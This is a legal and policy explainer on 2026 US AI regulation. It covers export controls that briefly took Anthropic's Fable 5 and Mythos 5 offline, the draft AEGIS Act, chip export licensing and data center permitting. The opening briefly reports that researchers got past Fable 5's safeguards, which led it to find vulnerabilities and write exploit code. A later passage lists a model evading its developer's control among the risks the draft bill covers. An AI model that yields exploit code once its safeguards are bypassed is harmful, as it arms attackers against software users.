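According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models.

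The government ordered a ban only on foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. This is why accounts of the episode differ.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did foreign access need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter; Anthropic disables both models | Yes, for both |
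| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Yes, apart from those exemptions |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request | No |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models | No |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | No |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | No |

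To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively. The Tunisian website Noqta adds that the letter included a warning that Commerce could reinstate the controls, though Commerce would have had that option without the warning.

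OpenAI's case was legally different because it received a request, not a license requirement. According to the Center for American Progress, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. If OpenAI had gone ahead, the executive order would have imposed no penalty. Commerce would have had to find a legal power to stop the company, as it had tried to with Anthropic.

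### Which law did Commerce use?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Lawfare explains that the letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually requires. Just Security notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors to China.

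The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

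Neither fits well. The regulation concerns certain countries, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from anywhere. It also isn't clear that a user who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

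Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers what may be Commerce's best reply, that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. The reply therefore looks weak when applied to ordinary users, though it would be much stronger for someone who could copy the weights.

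Treasury could not easily have filled the gap. It has already used its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the statute that grants those powers protects "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. Each agency has a different part of the authority the directive needed.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government a good argument that the case was moot. The same legal question could arise again if Commerce sends another letter.

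### What had the earlier tests settled?

The tests had produced evidence about Fable 5 but no decision that Anthropic could release it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and that none found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

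Good results from one part of Commerce therefore didn't stop the department from restricting the same model. CAISI's tests are voluntary, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were neither blocking nor approving releases under the testing agreements made in May. Export officials also have different concerns, including who might obtain a technology and what a foreign military might do with it, and strong safeguards only partly address them.

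The government has a sound reason not to let an early test bind it forever, since people discover new ways around safeguards after release. But an approval can be open to revision and still protect the company that holds it. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval when new evidence appears, but it must first offer the manufacturer a hearing unless the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health. Anthropic, by contrast, got a letter on a Friday evening that gave no details of the security concern.

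Commerce's later clearance was just as limited. It removed an export license requirement but did not settle the Defense Department's separate dispute with Anthropic, which had begun in February. Later that summer, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration was still fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk."

### From release to training

The June measures applied to releasing models and didn't require permission to train them. A developer that satisfied the government about one model got no promise about the next one.

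The export letter came close to regulating development because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If Commerce sent a similar letter about a model still in training, the run could lawfully continue, but foreign engineers would need a license to work on the model. A developer that depended on them might still have to stop the run. Commerce's legal argument would also be stronger than it was for Fable 5's customers, since engineers may handle the weights directly.

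Release controls also affect the decision to train. The hypothetical developer with the 200-megawatt site could finish its run in about three weeks, less time than a 30-day federal review would take. The company would have to pay for the chips and the building without knowing whether Commerce would later restrict sales to foreign customers.

### Is this licensing under another name?

The administration says participation is voluntary, the word the White House used in August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the executive order as stopping short of formal licensing. The administration could add that it acted against Anthropic because of a specific security report and lifted the controls after 18 days.

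Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that position harder to defend by describing the process as approval, which companies don't usually need under a voluntary program. In a post quoted by GovCon Wire, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5."

Critics with quite different politics use the phrase "de facto licensing." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also applies the label, but the group wants mandatory standards and a clear procedure for pausing dangerous models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could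 use secret criteria to punish a company he dislikes or reward one in which he has invested.

Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how a voluntary review can become hard to refuse. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which gives developers a commercial reason to take part. A developer could still decline and bet that the government won't escalate, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after June.

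Anthropic legally needed a license to serve foreign users between 12 and 30 June, but OpenAI never needed one. Since 30 June, developers have faced a voluntary review and the threat of another letter, and "de facto licensing" fairly describes the resulting pressure. But the label makes the arrangement sound better for developers than it is, because cooperating with the review gives them neither the published criteria nor the reliable permission that come with a real license.

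### The AEGIS draft: one agency and one court

Anthropic's proposed statute, the AEGIS Act, became public when Politico reported on the draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays that report, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

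The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of either:

- more than $1 billion in damage; or
- death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would assess developers periodically and have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finding it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could suspend a model by his own order.

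Commerce would probably have lost if it had gone to court under these rules in June, based on the evidence Anthropic has published. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a judge would have struggled to find that Fable 5 created an imminent billion-dollar risk. Commerce might have had evidence that it didn't share, but under the draft it would have had to show that evidence to a judge.

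The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Congressional Democrats have mostly resisted weakening the state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

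The risk threshold is also open to criticism. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. That doesn't prove the threshold is too high, because a judge would consider what a model might do next. The word "imminent" is the bigger obstacle, since the government might have good evidence that a model was dangerous but be unable to show that a disaster was close. If Commerce misjudged the danger or declined to act for political reasons, the NSA could not step in.

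Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require testing and independent evaluation. The company had argued in June for such a government power under a transparent statutory process. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company wants Congress to preempt state law only with a law at least as strong as the framework it published that month. Anthropic says the draft reflects that framework, so by its own standard the override is justified. Critics can fairly object that the company wrote both the bill and the standard, and that it has more reason than most to want to keep other agencies out.

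Even this draft might not give a developer one decision that binds every federal agency. The Commerce Department could argue that requiring an export license for foreign users doesn't suspend a model, although its last such requirement took two models offline worldwide. The Defense Department could probably still refuse to buy from a company. If the Environmental Protection Agency shut down a data center's unpermitted turbines, it could halt a training run without issuing an order about the model. A court would probably allow that, but the developer could argue that the agency had suspended development, and the result would depend on the bill's wording.

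## What does a chip export license leave unsettled?

A US export license lets a seller send particular chips to a particular buyer abroad. It doesn't establish that a model trained on those chips will be safe, or that the data center housing them has its local permits. It also doesn't guarantee delivery, because the buyer's government can block their import. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

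### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export licensing. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, destination, user and use. AI chips, and the servers that contain them, have their own entries on the department's control list. BIS rates them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

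The company that ships the chips applies for the license, so a developer that rents computing from a cloud company may depend on a license it never applied for and has never seen. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means it will usually reject them. It also writes exceptions that let companies ship without an individual license if they meet set conditions.

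Export controls still apply to a chip after it is sold. The owner may need a further license to send it to another country or transfer it to a new user in the same country, even if nobody involved is American. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery.

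### What a seller must promise to export the H200

The H200 is a 2024 successor to the H100, with the same processing speed and more memory. BIS presumed denial for sales to China until President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, the seller has to certify several things, including that:

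- the exports won't delay any American customer's order;
- production for China won't take factory capacity from equal or better chips for American users;
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

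None of these license conditions covers the models the buyer will train. A Chinese company could meet all of them and never check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. BIS can reasonably argue that it licenses a shipment and can't know what a buyer will train on the chips three years later. A rule about training would also be hard to enforce from Washington, but so is the screening of remote customers, which BIS did require.

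The license also leaves open whether the seller will owe a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States simultaneously raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range. The laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country on their way to China, and the tariff can apply when they enter.

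### Approved by Washington, not delivered to China

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and BIS approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts Tencent's share at 150,000 chips and Alibaba's at 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The listing doesn't cancel the licenses, but it is another case of two federal departments reaching different conclusions about the same companies.

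Some chips seem to have been shipped to China after May. RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from licensed sales there. By November the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* relays from Reuters a statement by Nvidia that mentions strict conditions and limited volumes but gives no reason for the halt.

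Beijing could also block the chips, and had already done so. In January 2026, just as BIS relaxed its policy, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the H200 into the country. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had cleared a first batch for a few large companies. Something similar had happened with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US limits. Washington promised in July 2025 to license the H20, and later that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip.

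It isn't clear how much of the gap between approvals and deliveries was due to Beijing, the American conditions, or the buyers' own doubts. Either way, a Chinese developer planning a training run around H200s needed separate approval from each government.

### Renting the chips instead

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a company in China couldn't lawfully buy advanced AI chips but apparently could rent time on them in a neighboring country. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

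On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule to restrict such rentals. The rule took effect on 19 November, although BIS is still collecting comments on it until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the center will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

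The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to the speed of the rented chips, not to the total operations in a run. At the speed assumed earlier for the 200-megawatt site, 750 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach S.B. 53's threshold of 10^26. A Chinese developer therefore can't realistically train a frontier model abroad while staying under the limit. Splitting the run between sites wouldn't help much, because BIS counts data centers that pool their computing as one, and the chips in a single run have to keep exchanging results.

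The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center in Norway bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and now wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers of new chips have to warn their buyers about this. Data centers already renting above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue.

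### What changes for a developer that trains remotely?

An American developer that rents chips abroad for its own use doesn't need a license under the new rule, but what it does with them can mean that the data center needs one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts computing that a customer from an unrestricted country uses to train models for a Chinese company, or to provide models to one. If the developer rented 5,000 H100s in Norway and then supplied its model to a company in Shanghai, the data center might need a license that it hadn't needed before.

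The developer should also expect more questions about its owners and customers. A chip supplier has to find out how the operator of a foreign data center screens its customers. If the operator can't or won't explain this, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops, but not systems that generate new content.

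Staying under 12 million TPP isn't always enough to avoid needing a license. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule already required one to export chips to a data center if a Chinese company would use more than half of its computing. A Chinese company renting 600 H100s in a data center with 1,000 would be under the new limit, but the older rule could still apply. BIS tells companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, and many will be surprised to learn that they did. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's account of past deployments "contestable."

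BIS may lack the power to do all of this, given its earlier advice that remote use of cloud computing isn't an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed explicit authority over rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law.

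BIS can answer that it is regulating the chips, which are physical goods, and that conditions on how a buyer uses exported goods are routine. Its position is therefore stronger than in June, when it restricted access to two Anthropic models without any transfer of hardware. The argument works well for chips exported after 19 November, but less well for chips that a foreign company bought years ago, when BIS's published advice was that the company could rent them to anyone.

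### A US cloud company builds in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American cloud company wants to install 20,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, and rent most of them to the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue. The company would go through roughly these steps.

1. **US permission for the chips.** Under a rule of 10 July 2026, BIS keeps a list of approved organizations in the UAE that can receive AI chips without a license. Freifeld reports that G42 and Core42, two Emirati companies, are approved, along with American companies including Amazon, Apple and xAI. If the cloud company's subsidiary isn't on the list, the exporter has to apply for a license.
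2. **Permission to build.** The company needs land, construction approval and electricity from Emirati authorities. A place on an American list supplies none of them.
3. **Security.** Some Emirati companies had to meet US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion to get earlier approvals. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) expects those measures to shape what the US government wants from others.
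4. **Customer checks.** BIS warns that approval "does not overcome" its rules on end uses and end users, and the new restriction on rentals is one of those rules. If the company rented 800 of its H100s to a Chinese firm, it would need a license, even though the chips had arrived without one.

The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the list, and it isn't obvious whether a customer who rents them from another country counts as an end user. The cloud company would want to ask BIS about this before signing a contract with the developer.

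A local partner could add a deadline, because the two Emirati companies' approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. BIS hasn't defined that phrase. If the cloud company had partnered with Core42, it might need new permission for Core42's later chip deliveries while the site was still under construction.

The UAE also reaffirmed a commitment to match its AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The cloud company can't fulfill that commitment for the UAE, but it could suffer if the US and the UAE had a dispute over it. The company also couldn't simply repeat its plan in neighboring Saudi Arabia, because no other Middle Eastern country has the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*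 (2026).

After these steps, the developer can begin training. The officials asked who would hold the chips and who would use them, but none of them examined the developer's safety framework.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to tie chip access to general security standards. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), BIS would have weighed the destination, the amount of computing power, and the security requirements the buyer agreed to.

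A cloud company could also have applied for a single authorization to build data centers around the world. In return, it would have had to meet security and reporting requirements and keep at least 75 percent of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The company in Abu Dhabi would have faced a published standard instead of a country-by-country negotiation.

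The rule came closer than any chip license to regulating the model itself. It would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes. But its purpose was to stop rivals from obtaining the weights, so a developer could have satisfied it with a dangerous model whose weights were perfectly guarded.

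Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in the same November 2026 rule that restricted rentals. The newer rule is stricter in one respect, because the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send a buyer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license, more than twice what a data center can now rent to Chinese companies.

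### Chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. It passes a defense authorization bill every year, and members often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. Lau and colleagues report that, as of 1 December 2026, lawmakers were circulating language from four chip bills for this year's version: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but there was no final text.

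The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving China remote access to them. BIS could then no longer approve such a sale, whatever conditions the buyer accepted. Whether the ban covered the H200 would depend on how the final text defined "most advanced." The ban on remote access would also give the November rule some of the statutory backing it lacks.

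The Chip Security Act deals with tracking chips after export, and its sponsors want the chips themselves to help verify their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade association, objects to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). The industry has an interest in avoiding the cost, but the objection has some merit, since a flaw built into a chip would be in every data center that bought it. Nvidia has meanwhile begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips.

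### Controls from the Chinese side

China also licenses exports. In August 2020, during the Trump administration's first attempt to force a sale of TikTok, China added personalized recommendation algorithms and several other AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, then needed Chinese permission to transfer the algorithm, even under a U.S. order to sell. An American developer could need the same kind of permission to buy AI technology from a Chinese company, or to bring to the United States work that its own engineers did in China.

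China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking equipment, could affect more developers. Rules that Beijing announced in October 2025 would have required a Chinese license even for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of these metals. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with potential military uses, would have faced case-by-case review. Developers don't buy rare earths themselves, so they would notice a refusal only if their chips arrived late. Beijing suspended the rules until 10 November 2026, so chip suppliers need to confirm whether it has extended the suspension.

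The two governments also bargain with their export controls. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, reports that Washington lifted a series of export controls that summer in return for more Chinese rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the limits on the H20 had been "a negotiating chip" in the same talks. A company that meets every condition of its license can still lose its supply because of an unrelated dispute.

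## Can national approval override local objections to a data center?

As of 4 December 2026, no federal approval lets a company build a data center on private land if the county refuses to zone the land for it. Congress could create one, as it has for terminals that import natural gas, but so far it has left the decision to state and local governments. The Trump administration has instead tried to speed up federal permits and offer federal land. A developer that can lawfully obtain chips still has to win over residents near the site or their local officials.

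### Five decisions before the power comes on

The hypothetical company with the 200-megawatt site would usually start with zoning. A city or county decides whether its code allows a data center on that land. If the code doesn't, the company has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit, and neighbors can object to the noise, traffic or loss of farmland at a public hearing.

The gas turbines need an air permit, normally before construction. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it too. The state agency estimates how much the turbines could emit and sets limits. Where the air already meets federal standards, a new plant generally faces a stricter review if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some types of plant.

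A company often has to deal with several offices over water. It may need a contract with the local water utility or the right to pump groundwater, plus permits for the cooling water it discharges and the rain that runs off its construction site.

The state utility commission is mostly concerned with money, particularly whether households will pay for power lines and plants that a utility builds for one customer. The utility or the regional grid operator then studies whether the network can carry the load and what upgrades it would need.

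| Approval | Who decides | Main grounds | Can a federal decision replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Land use, noise, traffic | Not on private land |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Emissions and local air quality | No, though EPA can change the federal rules behind it |
| Water permits | State agencies and local utilities; the Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands | Supply, runoff, pollution | No, and the Corps permit itself needs the state's certification or waiver |
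| Utility approval | State utility commission | Cost to other customers, reliability | No |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Capacity of the network, cost of upgrades | Partly, since federal regulators oversee interstate transmission |

None of these officials asks whether the model will be safe. Even the broad audit of data centers that Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August 2026 did not cover that question. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what regulators had to find out about each project: its owners, financing, power and water use, and effects on neighbors.

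### xAI's power plant across the state line

xAI, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, put its second large data center in one state and the power plant for it in another. The data center, Colossus 2, is in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, Tennessee. The gas turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, so Mississippi regulates their emissions.

xAI had already been through one dispute over turbines at its first Memphis site. It ran as many as 35 there, which the civil rights organization NAACP said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

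At first, xAI had reason to think it didn't need a permit in Southaven. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental agency described the company's turbines as "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, and it allowed them to run for up to 12 months. In January 2026, the EPA took the opposite view of such turbines, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

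The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for the stricter review (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The plant kept growing during the lawsuit, to 59 turbines in July (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026) and 69 in October (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

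In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that because EPA enforces the Clean Air Act, the federal government could end a private suit under it. It also argued that the suit threatened national security, because the Pentagon uses a version of xAI's Grok chatbot for intelligence and targeting. The department said the permit was up to Mississippi, which had "decided no permit was required."

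Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused on 19 October to dismiss the suit. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the act. On the other argument, she wrote that "the Court does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant." No court has yet tested more directly whether federal support for an AI data center can override an objection to it.

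On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan. xAI had relied on a state agency's letter, but the letter doesn't have the force of a permit, and the federal court read the plan differently. xAI has lost its main defense, but the judge has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. When The Vanguard USA reported the ruling, she had also not decided the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction against the turbines.

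xAI does have air permits for a set of permanent turbines, which are late. Mississippi Today reports that the state let some of the temporary ones run for another five months to cover the delay. In August the company said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

The lawsuit also suggests that local objections may not achieve much. Residents won both rulings, but the plant had more than doubled its number of turbines since they sued. If the judge eventually orders xAI to switch off the temporary turbines, the permanent ones may be ready to replace them.

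### What the 2025 order can speed up

President Trump signed White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) on 23 July 2025 to accelerate federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. Projects can also qualify in other ways, for example with a commitment to spend at least $500 million. The order has several parts that could help a developer:

- EPA must help speed up permits by revising its rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other statutes.
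- The Army must consider a standard nationwide permit for data center work in streams and wetlands.
- Agencies must look for categories of data center work that they can exempt from full environmental review.
- The Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to make federal sites available.

The instruction to EPA may matter most off federal land, because state air permits are based partly on federal rules. If EPA narrowed the list of turbines that need a federal permit, many states could do the same, but they wouldn't have to, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states regulate power plants more strictly than EPA does. The order doesn't override any state or local permit, and a president couldn't do that without Congress.

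In 2005, Congress gave FERC, the federal energy regulator, exclusive authority to approve terminals that import liquefied natural gas. Baltimore County in Maryland changed its zoning to ban such terminals after the energy company AES proposed one at Sparrows Point. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2008, but Maryland then refused water-quality certification, and the same court upheld that refusal in 2009. AES never built the terminal. New York later refused the same certification to the Constitution Pipeline. If a federal law overrode only zoning, a state could still stop a data center by refusing another permit.

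### Granite Rock and the limits of federal land

Building a data center on federal land would help with local zoning objections, because a county generally can't zone federal land. It would help much less with state environmental rules.

The leading case is about a limestone mine in a national forest near Big Sur, California. The Granite Rock Company had mining claims there, and in 1981 the Forest Service approved its plan for working them. The California Coastal Commission then told the company that it also needed a state permit. Granite Rock sued before applying, arguing that California could not require any permit for a mine the federal government had approved on federal land.

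In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for California. The majority distinguished land-use planning, which decides what land is used for, from environmental regulation, which limits the damage that use causes. It assumed that federal law barred the state from planning the use of national forest land. But it found that the state could still impose environmental conditions, noting that the Forest Service's own rules required miners to meet state air and water standards. Because the Coastal Commission might have imposed only environmental conditions, the mining company couldn't refuse to apply for a permit.

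The dissenters thought the distinction would fail in practice, because a state that can require a permit can also withhold it, and so decide what the land is used for. The majority partly conceded the point. It acknowledged that an environmental rule could be severe enough to make a project commercially impracticable, but it did not decide how to treat such a rule.

Suppose the Interior Department leased desert land in Nevada to the hypothetical company. The county probably couldn't insist that the land stay open for grazing. Nevada could still require an air permit for the turbines and limit their emissions. If no turbine on the market could meet the limit, the company could argue that the limit was in effect a ban on the data center, a question *Granite Rock* left open.

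States have less power over data centers on some military bases. On land where the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction, state laws passed after the state gave up the land mostly don't apply unless Congress says otherwise. Congress made an exception for air pollution in the Clean Air Act, which requires federal facilities to follow state air rules.

Building on federal land can also add an approval. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it may trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. A company building on private land with no federal permit or funding would normally avoid that review. A federal lease also does not include water or a grid connection.

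### Who controls the connection to the grid?

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, and leaves retail sales to the states. A large data center is hard to classify under this division because it is a retail customer but can draw so much power that the interstate network has to expand.

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to claim authority over connecting large customers directly to the interstate transmission network. State regulators objected, and FERC declined. On 18 June 2026 it issued narrower orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, telling each to justify or change its rules for connecting customers that need 50 megawatts or more. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026) says FERC thinks the studies for such customers should take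 60 to 90 days, though some now take about nine months. FERC also wants data centers to commit money in advance, so that other customers don't pay for upgrades if a project never opens.

The June orders did not by themselves change any grid operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner. They also did not override local objections. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026) notes FERC's finding that states will continue to regulate retail sales to these customers and the siting and construction of their projects. A developer that gets a faster study still needs the county's permission to build.

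FERC could try to go further. Commissioner David LaCerte said of exercising its unused authority that "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced." Any such claim would still concern electricity, and it's hard to see how authority over transmission would let FERC decide where in a county a data center can be built.

### Texas pauses its own grid

Texas runs most of its grid separately from other states' grids, which keeps it largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. On 3 August 2026, Abbott told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit data centers waiting to connect and to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. The queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centers. Together the projects had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

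Much of that demand would never have materialized, because developers often apply in several places for a single project. When ERCOT sorted the applications in September, it excluded 373 projects from its first group study and provisionally kept 362. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centers that could face delays at about 300.

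The pause didn't stop projects that made all their own power, since they didn't need a grid connection, or projects in the parts of Texas that ERCOT doesn't serve. An obvious response was to install gas turbines, as xAI had done. Turbines need air permits, so Abbott closed most of this gap on 21 September when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers as well.

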